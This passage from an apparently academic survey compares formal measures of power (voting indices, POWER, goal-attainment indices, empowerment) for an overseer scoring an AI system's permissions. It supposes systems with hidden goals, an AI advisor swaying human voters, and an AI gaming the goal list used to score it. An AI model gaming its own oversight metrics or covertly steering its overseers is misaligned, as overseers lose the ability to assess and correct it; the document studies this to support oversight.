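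This argument brings in the overseer's preferences, but Napel and Widgrén hold that the player's own preferences can matter too, because others respond to what they believe she wants, as foreign governments did with Gaddafi. If an analyst accounts for those responses but ignores the player's preferences, some of her apparent options will work only as surprises, because the others would have prevented them if they had expected them. Napel and Widgrén consider this a problem in many settings, but when an AI system may have hidden goals, surprise moves are what its overseer should worry about. The overseer grants permissions based on what she believes the system's goals are, and she needs to know what it could do with those permissions if its goals were different.

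Napel and Widgrén also reject Braham and Holler's distinction between a phobia, which removes a strategy from the game form, and a strong dislike, which leaves it in. Aversion turns into phobia by degrees, so Napel and Widgrén see no point at which the strategy should be removed. They would weight each choice situation by how likely it is to arise when people act on plausible preferences.

Weighting each action by its probability avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it can hide power that a model has and rarely uses. Suppose a model has permission to delete files, but training has made it refuse 9,999 times out of 10,000. It would score almost the same as a model without the permission, and the overseer would miss what could happen if someone found a way round the refusal.

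Their remaining point is that power comes in degrees, as danger does. Plutonium and a xenon isotope used in hospital scans can both cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. Braham and Holler had already accepted that power comes in degrees, so the disagreement is about what should determine the weights.

Braham and Holler (2005) answered in the same issue of the journal with *Power and Preferences Again*. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) group this rejoinder with the original article as analyses of "formal" power, which depends on the game form alone. In *Power, Outcomes and Preferences*, Holler and Nurmi (2005) described a continuing discussion over whether power reflects what agents want as well as what they can do, or whether power and preferences are separate.

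### A vote and a recommendation

An AI system's influence can depend heavily on other people's preferences. For example, if the system and two humans each have one vote and a proposal needs two votes to pass, the system decides the result exactly when the humans disagree. If each human independently votes yes with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| How the two humans vote | System's chance of deciding the result |
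|---|---|
| Each votes at random | 0.5 |
| Each independently votes yes 90% of the time | 0.18 |
| They always agree | 0 |

The Penrose-Banzhaf score is 0.5 in every row because the rules are the same and the score assumes that members vote by coin toss. An overseer writing rules for a committee whose members and business will change has good reason to use that score. For the current committee, the figure based on how its members vote is a better forecast, but only while they keep voting the same way.

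An average can also obscure the votes that matter most. Suppose four-fifths of proposals are routine, with each human voting yes 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are contested, with each human voting at random. The system decides 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.244 of all votes. Contested proposals are a fifth of the total but about two-fifths of the votes the system decides.

Now suppose the system has no vote and advises a single human, who makes the decision. She follows its recommendation 95 per cent of the time, whether it recommends yes or no. The probability that she says yes is therefore 0.95 if the system recommends yes and 0.05 if it recommends no, a difference of 0.9. The system's formal power is zero because it cannot force either answer. By the sensitivity measure, it has more influence as an adviser than it had as a voter in any row of the table.

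A game form can include the system's advice, in which case the human can choose among four rules: always say yes, always say no, follow the recommendation, or do the opposite. But the game form doesn't show that she nearly always follows the recommendation. If we treated the four rules as equally likely, the probability that she says yes would be 0.5 whatever the system recommended.

Braham and Holler could reply that the human has all the power and merely chooses to defer. She can stop deferring without any change in the rules, which is a real safeguard. But while she defers, changing what the system recommends will usually change what happens.

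Agreement between adviser and human doesn't by itself show influence. A system that only predicted her decisions could also match them 95 per cent of the time, even though reversing its recommendations wouldn't change what she did. To distinguish influence from prediction, an evaluator would have to vary the recommendation independently of the human's own view, for example by choosing it at random in a test.

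### Varying only the agent's own preferences

Basteck and Lojkine propose a way to combine the two positions. They take the other players' actual preferences as given and vary only those of the agent whose power they are measuring. The outcomes that result form the agent's menu:

Mᵢ(R₋ᵢ) = {φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) : Rᵢ is a preference that agent i might have}.

Here φ is the rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome, and R₋ᵢ is the preferences of the others. In the three-person vote, the system's menu is {yes, no} when the humans disagree and contains a single outcome when they agree. The menu's expected size is one plus the probability that the system decides the result, which gives 1.5, 1.18 and 1 for the three rows of the table.

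They also separate an agent's influence over her own results, which they call freedom, from her power over others. Suppose three people choose in turn among objects a, b and c, and the second and third both prefer a to b and b to c. The first person can have any of the three objects. If she takes a, the second person gets b, and if she takes b or c, the second person gets a. Her menu for herself therefore has three members, while her menu for the second person has two.

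This approach agrees with Braham and Holler that a measure of an agent's power should ignore the agent's actual preferences. A system that would never vote no still has that option if a no vote would change the result. The approach also agrees with Napel and Widgrén that the measure should include other people's preferences, because these determine which options the agent really has. This is compatible with Braham and Holler's case for excluding a player's own preferences, but not with their conclusion that power resides only in the game form.

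The approach also explains when average success is a reasonable guide to power. Basteck and Lojkine prove that if every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely for the agent, independently of the others' preferences, the expected size of her menu equals the number of outcomes multiplied by her chance of getting her favourite. When there are two outcomes and each human votes yes 90 per cent of the time, a system with such random preferences gets its favourite with probability 0.59, so its expected menu size is 2 × 0.59 = 1.18. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's reply about luck therefore holds under these assumptions, but it fails for a system whose training has made it share the humans' preferences.

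However, Basteck and Lojkine restrict their theory to strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report, so people have no reason to adjust their reports to what they think the agent wants. This restriction excludes cases like Gaddafi's, where the responses of others were the main source of disagreement. Basteck and Lojkine hope later work will extend the theory to include such responses.

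### When the system can change what others want

Holding other people's preferences fixed gives misleading results if the agent can change them. Suppose the AI system in the three-person vote also advises both humans, and each independently follows its advice 95 per cent of the time. If the system supports the proposal, the proposal fails only when both humans reject the advice, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. If the system opposes the proposal, it passes with probability 0.0025. Reversing the system's preference therefore changes the probability of passing by 0.995.

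But if we hold fixed the humans' preferences after they hear the advice, the system decides the result only when the humans disagree with each other, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. When the humans voted at random and the system had only its vote, its influence and measured power were both 0.5. Adding persuasion nearly doubled its influence but cut its measured power by about four-fifths.

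An analyst can correct this by holding fixed how people respond to advice rather than the opinions they end up with. In the example of the single human, the adviser then gets a value of 0.9 instead of zero. This correction requires evidence of how people would have responded to a different recommendation, which a record of their final votes does not contain.

People's responses can also change. Suppose the human at first followed the system's recommendation 60 per cent of the time, whichever option it recommended, and came to follow it 95 per cent of the time because the advice was good. The system's effect on her decision would have risen from 0.2 to 0.9. A measure that held her initial response fixed would miss this increase. To include it, the analyst would have to treat trust as something the system can build and predict how it would grow, including under goals the system has shown no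 sign of having.

### Scoring the two permission sets

The system is the only player in the example of the two permission sets, so no other player's response affects the outcome. Görlach and Motz's measure does not apply, because it replaces the system's preferences with another player's. We can still measure how much the lottery changes when the system's own preferences change. A simple way is to draw two rankings of the four outcomes at random and find the largest difference that switching between them makes to the probability of any event. This illustration loosely follows the sensitivity measure that Napel and Widgrén define for outcomes on a numerical scale.

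Under permission set A, the system picks whichever of w1 and w2 it prefers. Two random rankings disagree about this half the time, and the probability of w1 then changes by 1, so the average change is 0.5. Under B, the system picks the action that favours its top outcome. Two random rankings have different top outcomes three-quarters of the time, and the largest change in any event's probability is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The average is 0.45, so A gives the system slightly more power by this measure. If we instead count the lotteries on the system's menu, B gives it more power, because B offers four lotteries and A offers two.

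The scores also depend on which preferences we allow the system to have. If we consider only rankings that place w1 above w2, the system always chooses w1 under A, so A scores 0. Under B, its top outcome can still be w1, w3 or w4, and B scores 0.375.

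## The view that power is average success over many possible goals

On this view, an analyst works out how well the agent could do at each possible goal if it had that goal, and then averages the results. Because the measure covers all the preferences the system might have, the overseer does not have to pick them out. The formula includes utilities again, but they belong to the possible goals rather than to the agent itself. Two systems with the same options and skills get the same score, even if one wants w1 and the other wants w4.

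Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also averaged over preferences, but they varied everyone's preferences at once and looked for an equilibrium. The measures in this section vary the goals of one agent and treat everyone else's behaviour as part of its environment.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) follow philosophers who understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect to collect starting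 from state s.

The obvious measure is the average of V*_R(s) over a probability distribution D of reward functions. Turner and colleagues find two faults in it. The total includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no choice can change. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: a reward of 1/2 at every step adds up to 5 when γ is 0.9 and to 50 when γ is 0.99. They therefore subtract the first reward and rescale the rest, and call the result POWER:

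POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Once R(s) is gone, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse of that sum turns the total into a weighted average, so POWER is on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the second state always sends the agent back, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which lies between 1/2 and 2/3 because the agent can still visit the second state, but only every other step.

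The formula becomes simpler when outcomes are permanent. If an action takes the agent in one step to an outcome where it remains, the later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ) times the reward of that outcome, and the scaling factor cancels this out. What remains is the average of the best expected reward:

POWER = E[max over actions a of Σ P(w | a) R(w)].

The two permission sets fit this case. The largest of k independent uniform draws has an average of k/(k + 1), so it is 2/3 for two draws and 4/5 for four. Under permission set A, the system takes the better of w1 and w2:

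POWER(A) = 2/3 ≈ 0.667.

Under permission set B, action i has an expected reward of 0.7 times the reward of wi plus 0.1 times each of the other three. That is the same as 0.6 times the reward of wi plus 0.1 times the sum of all four rewards. The best action is the one for the outcome with the largest reward, and the four rewards sum to 2 on average:

POWER(B) = 0.6 × 4/5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68.

B scores slightly higher than A. The scores are close because a system with set A can still choose the better of the other two outcomes when its favourite is w3 or w4, which it can't reach. This happens half the time. On this scale, a system with no choice scores 0.5. This is the basis for the objection that POWER rewards luck. A system that could pick any of the four outcomes for certain would score 0.8.

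POWER avoids the instability of the index that counted forced events, since a one-in-a-million chance of failure would hardly change A's POWER.

This measure assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which a person buys a winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with five final states. Three are easy to find, but each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. To handle such cases, they replace the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores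 5/6. So an AI system can gain power by learning, even if its permissions stay the same.

### Goals that an agent attains or misses

POWER gives partial credit for a second-best outcome. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham count only whether a goal is attained. They want an AI system that preserves and increases the power of the people it deals with, so they need to score a person's power without knowing what that person wants.

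In their framework, a goal is a set of states, the ones in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability C(s, g) for a goal g in state s follows three rules:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state

This makes C the discounted probability of attaining the goal. If a person has a 0.8 probability of attaining a goal in exactly two steps and otherwise never attains it, and γ is 0.9, then C is 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648. Computing the expectation requires a model of how she would behave if she had goal g. The AI system's own policy stays the same for every g.

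Heitzig and Potham state six axioms for C, including that it must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The axioms still allow a family of formulas, which may transform capability values before and after taking the expectation. They considered adding stricter axioms but decided these would be hard to defend or would need complicated notation. Instead, they chose the simplest formula in the family, which they call a "pragmatic choice".

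They then combine the capabilities for all the goals into an index of individual power, measured in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1,

where the sum runs over every goal in a chosen family. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain, but no other goal, has log₂ k bits of power. Seven axioms lead to this formula.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
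| I1, neutrality | Only the capability values matter, not which goal has which value | Every goal enters the formula in the same way |
| I2, monotonicity | Power rises with every capability, without jumps | The formula is continuous and increasing |
| I3, independence | If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its capability value does not affect which situation ranks higher | With I1 and I2, power depends on a sum with one term f(C) for each goal |
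| I4, unreachable goals | Adding a goal with C = 0 changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and the same f works for any number of goals |
| I5, reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f is strictly convex: its slope increases with C |
| I6, delay invariance | Multiplying every capability by the same factor leaves rankings unchanged | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, and I5 then requires ζ > 1 |
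| I7, composition | Power over two unrelated situations is the sum of the power over each | The sum goes inside a logarithm |

Delay invariance alone would also allow f to be a logarithm or a negative power. Neither is defined at zero, and capability is zero for unreachable goals, so only positive powers remain. I7 has a logarithm because probabilities multiply. If a person acts in two unrelated situations and wants a particular result in each, her capability for the pair is the product of the two capabilities. The sums therefore multiply too, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum.

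Heitzig and Potham prove these steps under a condition they call coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The proof does not fix the unit of measurement or the value of ζ. They suggest ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. If a person can bring about any one of k outcomes, the index is log₂ k. If chance picks among the k outcomes with equal probability whatever she does, the index is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. Full control and pure chance are then equally far from zero, the score when a single outcome is inevitable. This convention is tidy, but someone who doesn't think of chance as a rival player has little reason to adopt it.

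The formula is older than most of the axioms. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, derived the sum from a shorter list of requirements but chose the exponent and the logarithm by hand. They set ζ above 1 so that an AI system maximising human power would try to reduce uncertainty, and described the choice of outer function as "somewhat arbitrary". The later axioms usefully show what someone has to accept to use the formula, but the preference for reliability is still a choice, because I5 simply states it as a requirement.

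### The preference for reliability

Which permission set scores higher depends on the exponent ζ. Suppose the system is fully rational, there is no discounting, and its possible goals are the four single outcomes. Under A, its capabilities are 1, 1, 0 and 0. These values stay the same when raised to any positive power ζ, so A always scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Under B, all four capabilities are 0.7, so the score is log₂(4 × 0.7^ζ).

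| ζ | Score for A, in bits | Score for B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.485 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.228 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.456 |

At ζ = 1 the index does not account for reliability, and B gives the system more power. A gives it more power once ζ exceeds about 1.94, where 0.7^ζ equals one half, so the recommended value of 2 puts A only slightly ahead. The axioms require only that ζ > 1, so someone who accepts all seven could still rank either set higher.

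The assumptions about discounting and goals depart slightly from the theory. The theory requires some discounting, but discounting would multiply every capability in both sets by the same γ and could not change the order. Coverage would require a goal that the starting state already satisfies, but such a goal would add 1 to both sums and, by the independence axiom, wouldn't change the order either.

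At ζ = 1, the score depends on the sum of the capabilities, which is the effective number of outcomes the system can choose. This sum is 2 for A and 2.8 for B. Basteck and Lojkine's expected menu size gives the same numbers when every ranking is equally likely.

At ζ = 2, the index also distinguishes B from a system whose only action picks one of the four outcomes at random. That system scores −2 bits, almost 3 bits below B, whereas the count of forced events gave both systems 1/16.

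*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) allows ζ to equal 1. It describes small values of ζ as favouring breadth (many moderate capabilities) and large values as favouring peak capability. It also drops the coverage condition, so a person who can't attain any goal in the family has an index of minus infinity.

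### When more options reduce power

A fully rational person never loses power on this index by gaining an option, but a person who makes mistakes can. Heitzig and Potham consider someone choosing from a menu of k actions, each of which leads to a different outcome. The probability that she picks the one she wants is

e^β/(e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how rational she is. If e^β is 9, she is nine times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. Longer menus contain more goals that she could attain but also more ways to go wrong. The index is highest when

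k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With e^β = 9 and ζ = 2, the best menu has eight options. She gets what she wants with probability 9/16, and her index is 1.34 bits. Her index would be 1.17 bits with either four or sixteen options.

This is an effect of bounded rationality, since the best menu length grows without limit as β increases. It also depends on the preference for reliability, because at ζ = 1 longer menus always raise the index. Heitzig and Potham consider the result an advantage, because an AI system that maximised a person's power by their index would offer her many options without overwhelming her.

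### Scoring the AI system instead of the person

Heitzig and Potham designed the index to measure people's power. An overseer who wants to score the AI system instead can swap the roles, varying the system's goals and using a model of how people behave. In their framework, people respond to what the system has done but cannot observe its policy. This suits a system with hidden goals, because people can judge it only by its behaviour.

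The preference for reliability is harder to carry over to measuring an AI system's power. When the power being measured is a person's, an AI system that discounts the person's unreliable options has a reason to make them reliable. An overseer who discounts the AI system's unreliable options will underestimate its power. Suppose w4 is the loss of all the company's data. At ζ = 2, B's 0.7 chance of bringing it about contributes 0.49 to the sum, and a chance of 0.1 would contribute 0.01. The overseer may not want to shrink those chances. She could drop I5, and the remaining axioms would then allow any ζ above zero. But if ζ is close to zero, a goal with a one-in-a-million chance counts almost as much as a certain one. Leaving ζ at 1 avoids both shrinking the chances and inflating them.

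A model of bounded rationality is also risky when the agent is an AI system. Suppose the overseer assumes that e^β is 9 and doubles the system's options from eight to sixteen. She has made the system weaker, according to the index at ζ = 2. If a more capable system with e^β = 99 replaces it, the score with the same sixteen options jumps from 1.17 bits to 3.59. The permissions that seemed to confuse the old system become useful to the new one. Assuming full rationality would protect her from this mistake, but it would also credit the system with the ability to pick winning lottery tickets.

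Heitzig and Potham recognise that a person's index does not measure the AI system's power. They call one possible result "inadvertent power seeking". If a system does research and tells people what it finds, they may be unable to understand some of the findings that the system understands, so it gains more power than they do. They think it debatable whether this matters as long as human power also rises. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that safety requires measuring both the AI system's power, to recognise when it is amassing power, and people's power, to track how much they retain.

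Comparing the system's power with a person's in bits raises another problem, because each score depends on a list of goals. If an analyst splits the system's attainable goals more finely than the person's, the system will look more powerful. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive human goals from language models, which have learned from a lot of text about what people want, but there is no comparable record of what AI systems might want.

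### Whether the goal prior hides a value judgment

The main objection to this approach is that averaging over goals still requires a value judgment. The analyst no longer needs to know the agent's goals, but has to choose how much weight the measure gives to each possible goal (the goal prior), and this choice can determine the result.

This is obvious with extreme priors. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal considered is to be in a particular dead-end state, an agent trapped there has the maximum POWER. The objection also applies to priors that treat all outcomes alike. In each row of the following table, the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

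| Distribution of each reward | POWER under A | POWER under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.190 | 0.246 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.990 | 0.960 |

When rewards are rare, it helps to be able to pursue any of the four outcomes, so B does better. When almost every outcome is rewarded, the system mainly needs to avoid the occasional bad one, and A does this more reliably. An analyst who treats the four outcomes impartially still has to decide how demanding the goals are.

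Heitzig and Potham's index also depends on the family of goals. Suppose each goal is to avoid one of the four outcomes rather than reach it. Under A, the system can avoid any single outcome with certainty, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Under B, it can avoid any single outcome only with probability 0.9, so it scores 1.848 bits at ζ = 1 and less at any higher value. A therefore ranks first even without a preference for reliability.

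Turner and colleagues' reply does not rely on any single prior. They take a distribution of reward functions and relabel the states in every possible way, moving the rewards to different states. They say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many relabellings favour the first state as favour the second.

This provably holds whenever the options in the first state contain a copy of those in the second. Suppose one agent can reach w1 or w2 for certain and another can reach only w3. If some distribution favours the second agent, swapping the rewards of w1 and w3 produces a distribution that favours the first. Distributions that favour the second agent can therefore never be the majority. This answers the objection because it shows that the first agent has more options without requiring a judgement about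 which outcomes are worth wanting.

This reply doesn't settle the choice between A and B. The distributions in the table treat every state alike, so relabelling leaves them unchanged. The first two rows favour B and the third favours A, so neither set has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions. The reply also gives every relabelling equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others to describe a real agent, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

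Ruiz-Serra and colleagues respond differently. They say that Heitzig and Potham's index "carries no prior" because the system computing it considers hypothetical goals one after another, without any belief about which one the person holds. The system does lack such a belief, but they also show that the index equals log₂ N plus the logarithm of an average over the N goals, with equal weight on each. The objection applies to these weights whether or not anyone believes that the goals are equally likely.

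Heitzig and Potham accept that the list of goals can distort the index, for instance by including many more variations of some goals than of others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which avoids choosing a separate list, but someone must still decide what counts as a separate state. In their 2025 paper, they had rejected single-state goals partly because the resulting list would not behave well when someone refined the model of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI system that maximises attainment capability can game the choice of its own list of goals, so an overseer would not want the system she is scoring to write the list.

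Some evidence suggests that the exact prior matters less for certain uses. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) tests attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to complete a set of auxiliary tasks. In small simulated worlds, the agents avoided unwanted side effects even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. A drastic action such as breaking something tends to change an agent's prospects for many goals at once, so even an arbitrary sample of goals can detect it. Ranking A against B is more sensitive to the choice of goals, because A and B differ in which goals they serve and how reliably, and an arbitrary sample would settle that trade-off arbitrarily.

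Heitzig and Potham also suggest updating the weights as evidence about a person's actual goals comes in. This is sensible for a system meant to help that person. But if an overseer did the same with an AI system's goals, the measure would come to depend on what she believed those goals were. As she became convinced that the system had one particular goal, its score would approach its expected success at that goal, and she could learn less and less from it about what the system could do if she were wrong.

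The prior doesn't affect the ranking if one permission set contains every action in the other. The best action in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one for any reward function, so a fully rational system with the larger set has at least as much POWER under every prior and at least as high an index for every family of goals. The principle of least privilege is already enough to decide such cases. The overseer needs a number when neither set contains the other, and in those cases the prior matters.

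She can still choose the weights without guessing what the system wants, by basing them on what she has reason to fear. If her only concern is losing the data at w4, she can give all the weight to the goal of causing that loss. The system's capability for that goal is 0 under A and 0.7 under B. Choosing the weights this way requires a value judgment about her own interests, but the scores would not depend on the system's goals.

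## The view that power is information flowing from actions to outcomes

The fourth view measures an agent's power by how much information, in bits, an observer who sees only the outcome could learn about the agent's action. The observer can learn something about the action if and only if the action makes a difference to the outcome. This measure is called empowerment, and calculating it doesn't require a list of goals or weights on them.

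### Mutual information and channel capacity

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If outcome w has probability p(w), the entropy of the outcome is

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action X and an outcome W, it is

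I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W | X) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once someone knows the action. The outcome reveals exactly as much about the action as the action reveals about the outcome. As Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains, an agent that maximises this quantity seeks varied outcomes but prefers actions with predictable results.

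Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If a system with permission set A takes action 1 nine times in ten, the outcome has an entropy of only 0.469 bits. If it always takes action 1, the mutual information is zero. Communication engineers faced the same problem when they wanted to measure how much information a noisy line could carry, regardless of what anyone sent. They used the line's capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all choices of how often to send each signal.

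Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied this idea to agents in 2005. They treated the environment as the line, with actions going in and later states coming out, and called its capacity empowerment:

𝔈 = max over p(x) of I(X; W).

Belikov notes that empowerment depends on the situation and the available actions, not on the policy the agent follows. It therefore measures ability. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this measure potential empowerment, to distinguish it from effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of behaviours carries.

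### Scoring the two permission sets

Under permission set A, each action always produces the same outcome, so knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome. Information is greatest when the system takes its two actions equally often, which gives A a score of 1 bit.

Under permission set B, the four actions differ only in their targets, so the best mixture again uses them equally often. The outcome then has an entropy of 2 bits. Given the action, the four outcomes still have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves an entropy of 1.357 bits. The system's power under B is therefore 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits, which is less than under A.

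The penalty is large, even though the action works 70 per cent of the time, because a miss misleads the observer. Before seeing the outcome, she gives each action a probability of 0.25. When the action hits its target, the probability she gives to the true action rises to 0.7, a gain of log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.485 bits. When it misses, that probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 1.322 bits. The average gain is 0.7 × 1.485 − 0.3 × 1.322 = 0.643 bits.

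The penalty shrinks quickly as the actions become more reliable. In the following table, each of four actions hits its own target with the stated probability and otherwise produces one of the other three outcomes at random.

| Probability of hitting the target | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 |
| 0.8 | 0.961 |
| 0.9 | 1.373 |
| 1 | 2 |

Raising the success rate from 0.9 to 1 adds almost as much empowerment as raising it from 0.25 to 0.7. B would match A if its actions succeeded about 81 per cent of the time. Empowerment therefore also favours reliability. Heitzig and Potham had to state their preference for reliability as an axiom and could adjust its strength through ζ, but in empowerment the preference follows from the logarithm and can't be adjusted. An overseer who fears losing the data at w4 has the same reason to worry when power is measured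 as empowerment.

### Several steps, and reacting along the way

For an agent that acts H times, Ji and colleagues give the original formula as

𝔈(s) = max over p(x₁, …, x_H) of I(X₁, …, X_H; S_H),

where s is the current state and S_H is the state after H steps. In a world without chance, this equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in H steps. On a large grid where an agent moves up, down, left or right, one step gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two steps allow 16 sequences of moves but only nine final squares, because up-then-right ends in the same place as right-then-up. The score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

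The original formula assumes the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which can greatly understate its power. Suppose a server displays one of two codes at random and unlocks if the system types the one displayed, and the analyst records only whether it ends up unlocked. A system that commits to a code beforehand unlocks the server half the time whichever code it picks, so its empowerment is zero. A system that reads the display first can choose to type the displayed code or the other one, so its empowerment is 1 bit. AI agents constantly read results before issuing their next command, so the version that allows reactions suits them better.

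Ji and colleagues allow reactions by replacing sequences of actions with "skills", each of which is a complete rule for responding to what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead let every action depend on earlier states, and they measure its effect on the whole history of states. This requires a change to the mathematics, because information now also flows from states to actions. A system that copies a random number from its screen takes actions that match the number perfectly, but it had no influence on what the screen showed. Ordinary mutual information would count the match. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which adds up, step by step, only what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what earlier states already revealed:

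Σₜ I(X₁, …, Xₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

### The case for leaving goals out entirely

Both POWER and the index of Heitzig and Potham need a goal prior or a family of goals, and changing it can reverse the ranking of A and B. Empowerment needs only the lottery that each action produces. It also uses weights on actions, but the maximisation determines them, so the analyst doesn't choose them.

Empowerment also doesn't count luck as power. It is zero exactly when every action produces the same lottery. A system that always gets w1 and has no alternative scores zero, and so does a system whose only action picks an outcome at random. POWER gave both of them 1/2, and Heitzig and Potham's index at ζ = 2 gave them 0 and −2 bits, respectively. Slight unreliability in the software also has little effect on empowerment. A one-in-a-million chance of each wrong outcome lowers A's empowerment by less than a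 ten-thousandth of a bit, whereas it cut A's share of forced events from 12/16 to 1/16.

A theorem in *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives the score a meaning that an overseer can use. Suppose a forecaster has to announce one probability distribution q over outcomes without knowing what the agent will do. If the agent then produces lottery p, her loss compared with someone who knew p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

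D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂(p(w)/q(w)).

Empowerment is her worst-case loss when she chooses the best possible forecast:

𝔈 = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q).

Under A, the best forecast gives w1 and w2 a probability of one half each, and the forecaster loses 1 bit whichever action the system takes. Under B, the best forecast gives each outcome a quarter, and she loses 0.643 bits. An overseer who knows a system's permissions but not its goals is in the forecaster's position, and empowerment is the largest such loss that her ignorance can cause. Ji and colleagues describe empowerment as the radius of the set of lotteries the agent can reach, which gives one meaning to a "wider" range of lotteries.

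Empowerment can also reflect the value of a resource that nobody has labelled as useful. Ji and colleagues simulated a small grid in which a key opened closed squares. They rewarded an agent only for being in states with high empowerment. The agent fetched the key, then went to the middle of the grid, from which it could reach the most places.

### What the measure leaves out

Heitzig and Potham object that the mixture of actions that maximizes the information "has no real use". In an example from Ji and colleagues, one option always produces w2, while another produces w1 or w2 with equal probability. Information is greatest when the agent takes the second option two-fifths of the time, but an agent that wanted w1 would always take it and one that wanted w2 never would.

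This would be a serious fault in a prediction of behaviour, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the mixture only to score a state. No mixture appears in the forecaster's version of the formula. The objection matters more to a designer who wants the calculation to produce a plan for each goal, as a calculation of goal-attainment capability can.

Heitzig and Potham also object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and this objection is harder to answer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which this problem leads to a bad choice. A person stands in a hall with four rooms and seven switches. She has three steps, and her goal is to be in one of the rooms. The switches do nothing she cares about. An assistant can either let the doors work and freeze the switches, or do the reverse.

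With the switches working, she can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the doors working, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That gives 13 histories and about 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would lock every door.

An overseer scoring an AI system could make the same mistake. Letting the system write anything to a scratch file that nobody reads might add thousands of bits to its score, while letting it delete the only backup might add one. The overseer can leave the file's contents out of the analysis, but then she has to judge which features of the state matter.

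Empowerment also assumes that the agent can choose any action available to it. If the analyst's model of the environment contains the password to a server, typing that password is an available action, and the system gets 1 bit for being able to unlock the server or leave it locked, even if it doesn't know the password. An overseer who wants a cautious upper limit may accept this, but it makes empowerment useless for telling a more capable system from a less capable one with the same permissions.

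### How empowerment compares with average success

Heitzig and Potham prove an inequality, their Proposition 3, that connects empowerment to their index of individual power. It covers a single choice with several possible outcomes. If the agent is fully rational, its possible goals are the single outcomes, and ζ = 1, then

I ≥ 𝔈.

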